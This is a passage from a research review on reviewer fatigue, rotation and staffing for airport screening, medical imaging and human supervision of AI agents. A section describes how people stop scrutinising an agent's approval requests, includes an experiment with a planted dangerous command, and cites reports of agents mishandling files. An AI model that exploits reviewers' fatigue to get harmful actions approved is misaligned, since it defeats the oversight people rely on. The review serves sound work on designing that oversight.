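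The evidence that the benefit disappeared is weaker than it looks from the two pairs of percentages. Detection with AI fell significantly, but the difference between that fall and the steady rate without AI has a p value of about 0.06, estimated from the confidence intervals. The number of adenomas found per patient was 0.27 higher with AI in early procedures and 0.11 higher in later ones, and these gains do not differ significantly either (p ≈ 0.2).

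The Montreal analysis was secondary, and the order of procedures was not random. Only doctors with longer lists performed fourth to seventh procedures, so the early and late figures may come from partly different groups of doctors. A fall could also occur if patients with a higher risk of adenomas tended to come early on days when doctors used AI.

Lagström, Bräuner and colleagues (2025), in *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, found no significant change in detection with AI between morning and afternoon at four Danish centres. Marking software raised detection by 11 points before noon and by 15.6 points after noon. The confidence intervals imply that detection with AI changed by between a fall of six points and a rise of 15 from morning to afternoon, which is hard to reconcile with a fall of ten points, as in Montreal.

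The Danish centres alternated between two weeks with AI and two weeks without it, so the trial was not fully randomised. Patients returning for a check after an earlier polyp made up 22 percent of the AI group and 14 percent of the group without it, which may have inflated the benefit of AI. This imbalance matters less for comparing mornings with afternoons, unless those patients tended to come at particular times. A doctor's first patient after noon might also be her first of the day, so the trial cannot show what happens late in a long list of patients.

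The three studies give no good reason to lengthen a doctor's list because she has marking software. The evidence for technique monitoring is better, although it comes from one hospital. Airports could try something similar by alerting a screener when she starts to clear images much faster than usual. Nobody seems to have tested whether this would keep detection steady through a longer spell, and screeners might come to ignore these warnings as well if there were too many.

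### Alternating assisted and unassisted work

Periods of unaided work might keep reviewers searching for themselves and reduce complacency. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996), people monitored an automated engine display while flying a simulated aircraft in three 30-minute sessions. Temporarily handing the engine task back to them improved their monitoring of the automation, whether the timing followed a model or depended on their performance.

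Short periods with automation did not seem to harm unaided work. In another experiment in the 1992 report, 24 people completed four cycles of ten minutes by hand, ten minutes with one task automated and ten minutes by hand again. Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant loss in performance when people returned to manual work. But each task was automated for only six people, and ten minutes is too short for a skill to fade.

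Loss of skill is a separate problem from complacency and may take months of assisted work to appear. A research report from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lists both among the problems that adaptive automation might reduce. Adaptive automation does more or less of the task depending on conditions such as high workload or poor performance. To check for lost skill, a supervisor could have the team review a set of stored images without AI every few months. By the formula in the section on measurement, about 200 targets each time would be enough to detect a fall in the hit rate from 90 to 80 percent, but not a smaller fall.

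Switching off useful software during real work also means missing some targets that it would have helped to find. Suppose AI raises the hit rate by g percentage points and reviewers do a share u of their work without it. The unaided periods pay for themselves only if they raise the hit rate during assisted work by at least

ug / (1 − u)

percentage points. If AI adds seven points and one spell in five is unaided, the assisted spells must improve by 1.75 points. With one spell in ten, they need to improve by about 0.8 points. The 1996 experiment suggests that some improvement is possible but gives no basis for predicting its size at a checkpoint or a clinic.

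Reviewers of stored images can avoid most of this drawback by doing their unaided spells on test images, where a miss harms nobody. The software could also show its marks only after the reviewer has recorded her own decision, which she can then change. That would preserve the software's help and give the supervisor a continuous record of unaided performance, but it would take longer. It may not stop reviewers from relying too much on the software, since the knife experiments also varied when the aid's verdict appeared, and people's results were still closest to what simply deferring to the aid would produce.

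Reviewers helped by AI still need rest between spells. *The effects of the type of rest breaks on return-to-task performance*, a study of people working with a partly automated system, favours active administrative tasks during which they can still watch the system. These left people more alert than passive rest away from it, and shorter periods away did better than longer ones. However, alert people can still miss targets, and in Helton and Russell's experiments rest restored detection better than any other activity. A reviewer who has to watch the software during her break is still monitoring, so that time should count as part of her spell.

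Until there is better evidence, a supervisor who introduces marking software should keep the existing time limit, and shorten it if reviewers speed up enough to reach the post's threshold for high load. She also needs a plan in case the software fails during a spell. In the 1992 experiment, people whose computer stopped improved once they had to find every fault themselves, but they still missed more than people used to a computer whose reliability varied. If the software stops, it would be prudent to slow the flow of items at once and bring in a colleague who has recently worked without it.

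## Rotation when people supervise AI systems that act on their own

An AI agent takes actions itself, whereas marking software only shows a reviewer where to look. The agent is usually a language model that can run commands, change files or send messages to reach a goal someone has given it. A supervisor may approve each risky action before it happens or read the agent's logs afterwards. Supervising an automated test car is similar, except that the operator sits behind the wheel and takes over when the car makes a mistake.

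No published trial seems to have varied how long people supervise AI agents before a break, or compared rotating people with leaving one person in place. A supervisor therefore has to judge which findings from other monitoring work apply.

### How the work compares with baggage screening

| | Baggage screening | Approving an agent's actions | Reading an agent's logs | Sitting in a test car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
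| Who sets the pace | The screener, within a limit of some seconds | The reviewer, while the agent waits | The reviewer | The car and the traffic |
| Memory of earlier steps | Hardly needed | Often needed | Nearly always needed | Needed for the last minute or so |
| Expertise | Recognising prohibited items | Understanding the task and the commands | Understanding the task and how the agent works | Driving, and knowing where the system is weak |
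| Clarity of the target | Usually clear | Often disputed | Often disputed | Usually clear, but brief |

A request for approval stays on the screen until the reviewer answers it, as an X-ray image does for an airport screener. But the agent stops work while it waits, which can pressure the reviewer much as a queue of passengers pressures the screener. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust in the agent.

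Reviewers need to remember an agent's earlier steps because an action that is harmless alone can be harmful after those steps. Deleting a folder is fine if the agent has backed it up, but the deletion request may not include that information. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) reports an experiment on this problem in which 80 volunteers each made 12 approval decisions. Two of the four screens tested showed the same facts about earlier steps, one in chronological order and the other linked to the steps' combined consequences. The experiment did not vary session length, so it cannot help set a time limit. It does suggest that a colleague who takes over in the middle of an agent's task needs a proper briefing, which would take more effort than changing reviewers between tasks.

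An unsafe action is also a less clear target than a knife in a bag. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a language model play three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about rules, and judge 125 actions by a coding agent. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of them safe and the cautious one only 45. Agreement among the three was moderate (a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Real people might agree more or less than the simulated reviewers did, but a supervisor who plants test items should choose actions that any competent reviewer would refuse, because a "miss" on a disputed action may only be a difference of opinion.

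Several earlier findings plausibly carry over. Reviewers who almost never see a harmful action will probably want more evidence before they refuse one, as airport screeners do when threats are rare. Automation complacency should also appear, since most agents are right most of the time. The 20- or 30-minute limits are harder to transfer, because an agent may ask for approval anywhere from two to two hundred times in that period.

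### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* defines approval fatigue as the point where people "stop paying close attention to what they're approving". Claude Code, the company's coding agent, by default asked users before running a command or changing a file. Users of such agents often avoid these requests altogether. In a study of 16 people reported in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three said they read the requests carefully, and 13 chose "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files, found 80 in which the user had let the agent act without asking. If the agent did ask, a single session could involve hundreds of requests.

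Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest measurement of a decline. In the company's experiment, 1,053 paid testers worked with the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command that could not run. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) blocked it. Testers overall blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more requests.

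This is a much steeper relative fall than any in the airport studies, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Those who had already answered 50 requests may have been the fastest clickers. Anthropic does not report how many testers were in each group. It also does not report how many harmless requests they refused, so readers cannot tell whether the fall reflects a stricter response criterion or poorer discriminability. The testers also had no project of their own to protect. Anthropic was using the results to justify replacing manual approval with an automatic check, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands however long the session had lasted.

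If the figures are roughly right, a reviewer's turn should end well before the fiftieth request. But by the same figures, rotation alone could achieve little, because reviewers who were always as fresh as the testers were early in a session would still let through 83 percent of the dangerous commands. People and software also didn't make up for each other's errors. The testers blocked only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the automatic check allowed.

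Tiredness is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because users of Claude Code reject 3 percent of requests for single actions but 39 percent of the plans it proposes. A plan gives them more to disagree with, but it also comes less often and is easier to understand than a line of code. A designer can change how often requests come and how easy they are to understand without hiring anyone.

Habits may also build up over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code) written by AI agents. The share they approved rose from 30.1 percent in the first half of their reviews to 36.8 percent in the second. Their comments on particular lines of code fell by 22 percent from the first tenth of their experience to the last. Approvals of code written by people fell over the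 same months in the same projects, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

Yu and colleagues think the reviewers had become used to approving agents' work, but the researchers didn't measure the quality of that work. If the agents improved, the reviewers were right to approve more, and they may have commented less partly because there was less to criticise. The reviewers also took longer to respond (a median of 13.5 hours instead of 3.9), but this time is measured from when the agent submitted the code and is probably mostly waiting.

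They recommend rotating reviewers so that nobody handles too large a share of the agents' code, but they haven't tested this. A ten-minute break would do little to undo a habit that took months to form. Sharing the work among more people would slow the habit's growth, but members of a fixed team would eventually form the same habit unless it fades while they are away from the work. Nobody has measured whether it does.

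### A visible failure and the defects that follow

Reviewers may become more careful just after seeing an agent fail. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Looks Fine to Me* with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each used a coding agent to write six short functions, in two rounds of three. In every round, the agent produced one correct function, one with a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and one with a silent defect that passed them. In one task, for example, the agent's code added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

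The order of the three tasks varied between participants, but each participant kept the same order in both rounds. Over both rounds, participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. The table groups these defects by their position in the round.

| Position of the silent defect | People | Silent defects fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the visible failure | 18 | 14 of 36 (39%) |
| Immediately after the visible failure | 12 | 12 of 24 (50%) |
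| After the visible failure and one correct task | 6 | 1 of 11 (9%) |

The difference between the last two rows is statistically significant (p = 0.046). Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure makes people more alert, but that one success can make them less alert again. They call the evidence suggestive because the last row depends on six people. The published figures also differ by one success. The paper gives an overall rate of 40 percent after a visible failure, which is 14 of 35, but the counts of 12 and 1 add up to 13. One of the paper's p values fits 13 of 24 better than 12 of 24, so the missing success probably belongs in the middle row, which would not weaken the result.

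The bottom row, where people fixed 9 percent of silent defects, is harder to explain. If extra care had simply worn off, they should have gone back to fixing about 39 percent, as they did before the visible failure. Chance may account for much of the difference. Task difficulty may too, since people fixed 8 percent of the silent defects in the hardest tasks and 75 percent in the easiest, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for this. For these six people, the silent defect was also always in the last task of the round, when they may have wanted to finish. The gap between 39 and 50 percent is too small to show that a visible failure helped.

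Participants fixed 28 percent of silent defects in the first round and 51 percent in the second, so the study does not support the idea that oversight gets steadily worse through a session. They saw their results between the rounds, and several said that learning of a failure made them check more thoroughly. Practice may also have helped. Nobody took a longer break or handed over to a colleague, so the experiment cannot show whether feedback works better than relief, though feedback costs much less than relief.

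Supervisors can't rely on reviewers to know when they need relief. In 34 of the 43 cases where reviewers in the study failed to fix a silent defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Using idle keyboards to decide who needs relief would be counterproductive. Reviewers went without typing for 62 percent of the time on tasks where they fixed the silent defect, compared with 43 percent on tasks where they did not, presumably because they were reading.

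More skilled programmers also fixed a larger share of silent defects, from 17 percent for beginners to 39 percent for intermediate programmers and 57 percent for advanced ones. The study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the large differences suggest that a rested novice may be a poor replacement for a tired expert.

### How more requests can make oversight less safe

If scrutiny falls with each request, a system that refers more actions to its reviewer may let more harmful ones through. Turan models this by assuming that a reviewer's reliability, r, depends on the number of requests she has already handled, ℓ:

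r(ℓ) = max[0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)]

If the reviewer's capacity, C, is 25, she makes no mistakes in her first 25 reviews. Her chance of stopping a harmful action then drops by two percentage points with each review until it levels off at 20 percent at the 65th.

Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions, ten of them harmful and spread evenly through the session. A selective filter sends the reviewer 40 actions, including nine of the harmful ones. Her reliability averages 94 percent over the 40 reviews, so she stops about 8.5 of the nine. About 1.5 harmful actions get through, including the one she never saw. If the filter sends her all 100 actions, her reliability averages 56 percent, and 4.4 harmful actions get through.

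Turan's model does not include reviewer rotation, but rotation is simple to add. The table assumes that each new reviewer starts fresh and loses nothing in the handover.

| Actions sent for review | Reviewers | Harmful actions that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | One | 1.5 |
| 40 | Two, with 20 each | 1.0 |
| 100 | One | 4.4 |
| 100 | Two, with 50 each | 1.3 |
| 100 | Four, with 25 each | 0 |

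In this model, reviewing every action is the safest choice when there are enough reviewers and is dangerous only when there are too few. However, sending one person 40 well-chosen actions is nearly as safe as having two people share all 100, and it takes 60 fewer reviews.

These results follow from the model's assumptions, and Turan says the model is not a finding about real people. The most generous assumption is that a fresh reviewer never errs. If fresh reviewers stopped only 17 percent of harmful actions, as Anthropic's testers did early in a session, four of them would still let through 8.3 of the ten harmful actions.

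In Turan's simulation, a filter combining a language model and fixed rules scored the 125 actions for risk. At a capacity of 25, the smallest share of dangerous actions got through (42 percent) when the filter referred 64 percent of all actions to the reviewer. When it referred everything, 57 percent got through. About two-thirds of the 125 actions were dangerous by Turan's labels, far more than in ordinary work, so the best share to refer will differ there.

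Reducing the number of approval requests is worth trying before adding reviewers. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, describes systems that ask the user to approve a whole plan instead of every step, and others that let an agent act freely inside a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer. A sandbox protects the user only if it is set up correctly. Choosing "always allow" also reduces interruptions, but it gives the agent more power without making that obvious to the user.

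A filter could also send fewer requests when the reviewer is busy. Conklin, Gao and North (2026) propose this in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* for submarine technicians who monitor computer security alongside other duties. Software would estimate the technicians' load from the vessel's depth, manoeuvres and nearby traffic, and hold back minor alerts when the load was high. It would lower the threshold for alerts again whenever open communication links made an attack more likely. Conklin and colleagues have not yet tested whether the estimate predicts how well people review alerts.

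### The published case for rotation

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make the most direct case for rotation in their position paper, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They argue that supervising agents wears down the attention, judgement and skill that the work requires. Their many recommended remedies include compulsory breaks, sharing long tasks among several people, and rotating people between tasks or between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task.

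The two studies cited in support of rotation both predate today's AI agents. The 1996 engine-display experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy supports alternating between assisted and unassisted work, but the same people stayed at the controls throughout. Cummings and colleagues (2013) studied boredom and distraction among people supervising several unmanned vehicles. Their findings are a reason to look for a remedy, but they did not test rotation.

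The related advice on breaks and shifts has similar support. For breaks, Mitchell and colleagues cite Helton and Russell's brief laboratory experiments. For shifts, they cite the US rules on flight crews' duty hours and rest, which are not evidence about detection. The recommendations are sensible guesses from neighbouring fields, and anyone who adopts them should expect to test them.

They also argue, independently of these studies, that breaks and rotations work whether or not the reviewer notices that her judgement is slipping. This favours a fixed limit over asking people to stop when they feel tired. It also fits the findings that the programmers who missed defects were confident and that the airport screeners did not stop sooner when they were busy.

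Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output and letting a missed one trigger a break or a change of reviewer. A single miss is too weak a signal for that. A reviewer who catches 90 percent of planted errors has a 65 percent chance of missing at least one of ten, so the rule would often relieve people who were performing normally. If reviewers caught only 17 percent, it would relieve five in six of them at the first test. Planted errors are better suited to setting the limit for a whole team, based on many people's results. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers may use it for other purposes.

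Rotation is also difficult when the overseer is the agent's user, as most programmers are. A colleague could take over the approvals but would not know what the user wanted. Such users can realistically only take a break or switch to a different duty after a set number of requests. Relief by a colleague suits organisations that employ dedicated overseers, who can learn several projects. Mitchell and colleagues point out that separate overseers also have less reason to approve an agent's output without scrutiny if they do not benefit from it.

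*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes intervening in single outputs from monitoring a system over days or weeks to prevent future harm. People who do this longer-term monitoring by reading logs have to remember what was normal last week, so it seems better to keep their shifts short but bring the same person back to the same agent. They also need to know how much to read. In workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 test answers. Many tried to check every one, which they found ineffective and frustrating.

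### What the law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on the system, interpret its outputs, and intervene or override it. Unlike the rule for airport screeners, the article does not limit how long a person may monitor without stopping or set a minimum break.

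An organisation could still struggle to defend oversight by an exhausted reviewer. Faas and colleagues describe a widely used account in which an overseer is effective only if she has the power to intervene, enough knowledge, the right motives and control over her own conduct. Fatigue can take away that control. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. A written rota does little to show this. Records of how many planted errors reviewers caught early and late in their spells would be better evidence.

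### Operators of automated test cars

The operator of a test car has the least control over the pace of her work. She may have nothing to do for an hour and then have only a second or two to brake. Her task resembles the Mackworth clock test more than any kind of image review does, so the decline in vigilance that researchers have found in drivers of automated cars probably affects her too.

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its operator was looking at her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board mainly blamed her distraction, but also blamed Uber's poor supervision of its operators and its failure to guard against automation complacency. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one some months earlier. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes, so rotating operators every 20 minutes would not have prevented the crash.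 A second person in the car, or a camera that warned the operator when she looked away, might have prevented it.

A time limit is still useful because most operators who lose concentration are not looking at a phone and may not realise it. The evidence on live feeds does not support stints longer than 20 to 30 minutes at the wheel. Two operators can take turns, but they should park to change places because they can't safely do a handover briefing in moving traffic. A three-minute stop after every half-hour of driving takes up about 9 percent of the total time. The off-duty operator should not watch the road or a screen of sensor data.

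## Staffing a rota and testing it against alternatives

A test car with two operators costs twice as much in staff as a car with one. Posts that are close together can share a pool of reviewers who relieve one another, which is cheaper. The number of people the pool needs on duty is

people = posts × (minutes on + minutes off) ÷ minutes on

Staffing ten posts takes 15 people if they work 20-minute spells with 10-minute breaks. With 40-minute spells and the same breaks, it takes 12.5.

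That saving assumes that nobody does anything useful between spells. If reviewers spend the time on a job that somebody else would otherwise have to do, such as searching bags by hand, the rota costs less than it seems. Changeovers add to the cost. If each one takes a minute of an extra person's time, and reviewers spend a share u of their time off on useful work, the net cost in people is

posts × [minutes on + 1 + (1 − u) × minutes off] ÷ minutes on

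| Use of the time off | 20 on, 10 off | 40 on, 10 off | Saving from longer spells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest, ignoring changeovers | 15 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| Rest, one minute lost per changeover | 15.5 | 12.75 | 2.75 |
| Half useful work, one minute lost | 13 | 11.5 | 1.5 |
| All useful work, one minute lost | 10.5 | 10.25 | 0.25 |

In the last row, 20-minute spells need only a quarter of a person more than 40-minute ones, so there is little reason to lengthen them to save staff. The airport still has to train everyone in the pool for both jobs.

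The formula gives the number of people on duty, and the payroll must be larger to cover absences. *Simheuristics for Strategic Workforce Planning at a Busy Airport* (Wiesflecker, Tomasella and Archibald, 2024) allows for 28 days' paid leave a year and 15 percent unforeseen absence at a large UK airport. Someone with 260 working days a year is then available for about 76 percent of them, so 15 people on duty requires about 20 on the payroll, and 12.5 requires 16.5. The US screening agency's staffing model had no separate allowance for leave and sickness until 2007, according to *Aviation Security* (2007), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditors. Before then, the agency staffed each airport for a busy month and relied on the spare capacity in other months to cover absences.

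Absences also shorten breaks more on the leaner 40-minute rota. If 15 percent of the staff are absent and nobody replaces them, the 10-minute break shrinks to 5.5 minutes on the 20-minute rota and 2.5 minutes on the 40-minute rota. Keeping the full break would mean lengthening the spells to 36 minutes and 160 minutes respectively. Some of the 2.5 people saved by the leaner rota should therefore probably stay on as spare cover.

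### What published schedules aim for

Researchers who schedule screening staff mostly try to cut queues or paid hours. *A column generation approach to solving the multi-activity shift scheduling problem* (Legtenberg, 2020) aims to minimize the paid hours needed to cover the checkpoints at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. Its model keeps teams of five together, partly because a lane shuts briefly whenever a new team takes over. It also sets a minimum and maximum time for a team to stay at a checkpoint, and adds walking time to the breaks. *Schedule optimization and staff allocation for Airport security checkpoints* (Brun, Feron and colleagues, 2025) plans lane openings so that no passenger waits more than 45 minutes. The US model that GAO audited was designed to find the fewest officers who could keep waits within ten minutes.

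These goals do not include detection. A limit on the length of spells can be added to such a model as a rule that every schedule must obey, but the model then leaves out the trade-off between missed threats and staff costs. Some rosters have no such limit. *Airport Security Workforce Planning* (Wiesflecker, 2025) lists the rules for about 330 security officers at Edinburgh Airport. An officer on a nine-hour shift gets breaks of 45 and 30 minutes, with at least an hour and a half of work before and after each. The list has no rule about time at the X-ray, presumably because the officers on a lane arrange that among themselves. A supervisor will need the login records to find out how long people spend at the screen.

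The Edinburgh case also shows why a calculated staff saving may not reduce the payroll. The airport's lanes come in pairs that share a body scanner. Opening the first lane of a pair takes 12 officers, and opening the second takes five more. In Wiesflecker's simulations of a UK airport with this layout, 10 percent less demand cut staff hours by 4.9 percent, and 10 percent more demand raised them by 1.8 percent. Saving 2.5 people is therefore most useful if the supervisor has other work for them.

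### Shorter spells or a second reading

On the 40-minute rota each post takes 1.25 people, so the 2.5 people saved could staff two more posts. Those two posts could give a second reading to 20 percent of the items from the other ten. If h is the first reader's hit rate, s is the share of items with a second reading and q is the share of the first reader's misses that the second reader catches, the total hit rate is

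h + s × (1 − h) × q

Suppose each reader catches 85 percent of targets, their errors are independent, and either can raise the alarm. Total hits then rise from 85 to 87.55 percent. Shorter spells would be a better use of the same people only if they raised hits by more than 2.55 percentage points.

It is optimistic to assume that readers' errors are independent, because the targets that one reader misses tend to be hard for everyone. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, followed 99,013 Dutch mammograms. Two radiologists read each one without seeing the other's decision, and either could have the woman recalled. The first reader found 616 cancers and missed 250. The second reader caught 82 of those 250, or 33 percent. The other 168 were found later, six in a further check and 162 before the woman's next screening.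 If the two readers' errors had been independent, the second would have caught about 71 percent of the cancers that the first missed.

Some of the 162 later cancers were probably invisible on the mammogram. Even if half of them were invisible, the second reader caught only 49 percent of the visible cancers that the first had missed, compared with the 78 percent expected if the two readers' misses were independent. The table applies both results to the ten posts. The figures for shorter spells come from the airport studies.

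| Use of the 2.5 people | Estimated gain in hit rate |
|---|---|
| 20-minute spells instead of 40, average load | 0.5–0.8 points |
| 20-minute spells instead of 40, high load | 0.7–2.8 points |
| Second reading of 20% of items, independent errors | 2.55 points |
| Second reading of 20% of items, errors overlapping as in the Dutch study | 1.0–1.5 points |

A second reading still seems better at an average load, though by less than a point, and bags may differ from mammograms. At a high load, either option could be better. A supervisor with 15 people could use both, with 20-minute spells for everyone at the morning peak and a second reading in the quieter hours.

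False alarms rise too. If each reader stops 5 percent of harmless items independently, a second reading of 20 percent of items raises the rate to 5.95 percent. Among 1,000 items with 20 targets, that means about nine more false alarms for half a target. The Dutch readers did better, with 6.5 unnecessary recalls for every extra cancer, compared with 3.8 for every cancer that the first reader found. In all, false positives rose from 23.4 to 28.7 per 1,000 women. (The abstract gives 24.4 for the first figure, which does not match the counts.)

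The Dutch figures suggest that adding a second reader does more than raise the number of women recalled, which a supervisor could do at no cost by telling the first reader to recall more. By the d′ formula, a single reader who loosened her criterion until she found as many cancers as the pair did would have had about 46 false positives per 1,000 women, more than the pair had.

Arbitration, as in the English programme, can limit the extra recalls. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* reports that some centres reviewed recalls even when both readers agreed, to keep the number down. But arbitration takes more staff time, and arbitrators can overrule a correct alarm.

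How the two people work together also matters. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier experiments in which two people searched for rare targets together and found no more of them. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* cites a laboratory mammogram task in which double reading cut misses significantly. It also cites an experiment in which people missed fewer rare targets when each looked for different types. The results are hard to compare, but it seems prudent to have the second reader work alone, without knowing the first reader's decision.

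Readers may also take less care when they know a colleague will check their work. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* notes that a second check helps partly because more time goes into each item, so a first reader who hurries reduces that benefit. Coolen and colleagues acknowledge that their radiologists might have read differently without a second reader, in which case the 616 cancers understate what one person could find alone.

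Choosing which items get the second reading could help catch more misses. If the supervisor picked items that reviewers had cleared late in busy spells, and this 20 percent contained 40 percent of the misses, the gain would double. At an airport, a bag has to wait for the second decision, so choosing only a small share also limits delays.

### Remedies that leave the spell alone

Capping the task load is the most direct response to the finding that detection falls faster at busy posts, but the laboratory evidence for it is mixed. According to Speed and colleagues' summary of the analysis by See and colleagues, a faster flow of items worsened the loss of discriminability in some kinds of task but reduced it in others, and no item in those experiments stayed in view for more than a second and a half. Slowing people down is also not enough in itself. In the experiments with paired searchers,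 forcing people to respond more slowly did not help them find rare targets.

A cap can also require more staff than short spells. Suppose ten posts each handle eight images a minute at the morning peak, and the supervisor limits them to six. She then needs 13.3 posts to keep up, which takes 16.7 people on the 40-minute rota, compared with 15 on the 20-minute rota without a cap. If she doesn't add posts, passengers wait longer, and an airport with a target for waiting times can't accept that for long. Caps suit mammograms and agents' logs better, because these can usually wait for a quiet hour.

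Software might also divide cases between an AI system and a human reviewer. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) proposes a method that does this according to how much the reviewer has already handled. It assumes that the reviewer's accuracy rises during a warm-up and then falls along an S-shaped curve, and that cases handled by the AI do not tire the reviewer. The tests used simulated people, so anyone adopting the method would first have to measure the curve for real reviewers.

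Selection looks more effective on paper, since the earlier rough estimate for giving the X-ray to the better half of an airport's screeners was four points, more than any figure in the table above. Training has no comparable estimate because nobody seems to have tested it against shorter spells at the same cost. Training is also worthwhile only if people stay, and GAO reports that in 2006 about 46 percent of part-time US screeners left, compared with 16 percent of full-time ones. Part-timers make a rota with many reliefs easier to fill, so an airport may have to choose between a flexible rota and experienced screeners.

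Feedback on planted items is easy to add where the software already exists. Only one of the seven remedies in the experiments with paired searchers raised the detection of rare targets. It used short bursts in which targets were common and people were told whether they had been right. False alarms also rose, which suggests that the bursts made people more willing to report a target. A supervisor could try a few minutes of such practice at the start of a shift. Planting items alone may achieve no more than adding a second reader, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases gave no better sensitivity than double screening.

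An even cheaper remedy is to let reviewers correct their last decision. People searching for rare targets get used to answering "no target" and sometimes press the key before they have registered what they saw. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* cites an experiment by Fleck and Mitroff in which letting people correct their last response reduced misses. This would help when a reviewer pressed the key too soon, but not when they never noticed the target.

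Letting reviewers end their own spells early requires more staff. If reviewers with a 40-minute limit stop after 32 minutes on average, ten posts need 13.1 people instead of 12.5, and someone has to be free to take over at short notice. The airport and mammogram studies allowed early stopping but did not compare it with fixed spells of the same average length.

### A trial that compares plans of equal cost

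A fair trial gives both plans the same number of people. Under plan A, a team of 15 covers ten posts in 20-minute spells. Under plan B, the same 15 people cover twelve posts in 40-minute spells, with two of the posts used for second readings. Each team tries both plans in turn, which is called a crossover design. The supervisor draws lots to decide which half of the teams starts with A.

It is better to assign whole teams than individuals, because one reviewer's relief is another's start, and people on different rotas would keep disrupting each other's breaks. Comparing each team with itself removes the stable differences between people, which are much larger than the likely effect of a rota. The random order deals with changes over time. Let τ be the true advantage of B and π the change in hits between the first period and the second for any other reason, such as winter coats giving way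 to summer luggage. Teams that go from A to B change by τ + π, and teams that go from B to A change by −τ + π. Half the difference between the two is

½ × [(τ + π) − (−τ + π)] = τ

so the effect of the season cancels out.

This comparison fails if habits carry over from one plan to the next. Reviewers who learned to hurry during long spells may keep hurrying after the switch, which would make the measured difference between the plans too small or too large. Leaving out the first week or two of each period reduces the problem. If the results still depend strongly on which plan came first, the supervisor can compare the plans using only the first period, though this takes far more data.

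The number of teams matters as well as the number of planted items. Six teams allow only 20 ways to choose which three start with A, so even the most lopsided result would arise by chance 10 percent of the time in a two-sided test. Eight teams allow 70 ways to choose which four start with A, which lowers that figure to about 3 percent. Detecting a rise in hits from 85 to 86 percent takes about 19,400 planted items on each plan. If ten posts each handled five images a minute and 2 percent of the images contained a planted item, collecting that many would take about 40 eight-hour days, and somewhat longer once the analysis accounts for results from the same person being similar.

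The closest existing model for testing a rota is the English trial of reading order. *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* describes it as double-blind, with a year of data from each centre. Reviewers will know which rota they are working, but the analyst can work with the plans labelled X and Y until the results are final.

Before the trial starts, the supervisor should write down four things:

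- **The main outcome.** This should be the share of planted items that the whole system catches, including those that only the second reader finds. False alarms, queue times and missed reliefs come next. Someone who tests ten unrelated outcomes at the 5 percent level has a 40 percent chance of at least one spurious result.
- **The smallest difference that matters.** If B is more convenient, the supervisor might accept it unless it loses more than one point. The whole confidence interval then has to lie above a loss of one point.
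- **The period.** The dates should cover similar traffic for both plans, and should not change because early results look promising.
- **The stopping rule.** Five looks at the growing data, each at the 5 percent level, raise the chance of a false finding to about 14 percent. One look halfway, with a stop only if either plan is worse at p < 0.001, adds almost nothing to that risk and still protects the public from a serious loss.

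For second readings, the software has to keep a planted image in the bag until the second reader has decided, and it should show neither reader any feedback before then. The supervisor should also allow time to negotiate the rota. At Edinburgh, union representatives approve each new roster, and Wiesflecker reports that this can take several months.

### Signs that a rota is failing

Most rotas will never be tested in a trial, and one that did well in a trial can still become less effective afterwards. Routine records give some warning that a rota is failing, but each sign could have another cause, which the supervisor needs to check.

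| Sign | Possible innocent explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions get faster and alarms rarer during a spell | Fewer targets or easier items | Do both return to normal after a break, and do planted hits fall? |
| Reliefs come late or not at all | A brief emergency | Compare login times with the rota over several weeks |
| Misses cluster just after changeovers | Difficult items arrive at those hours | Move the changeovers by ten minutes and see whether the misses move too |
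| Misses cluster late in spells | A regular busy period | Compare late and early minutes at the same task load |
| Reviewers rarely disagree with an AI system or ask for more information | The system has improved | Have a rested colleague repeat a sample of the reviews |

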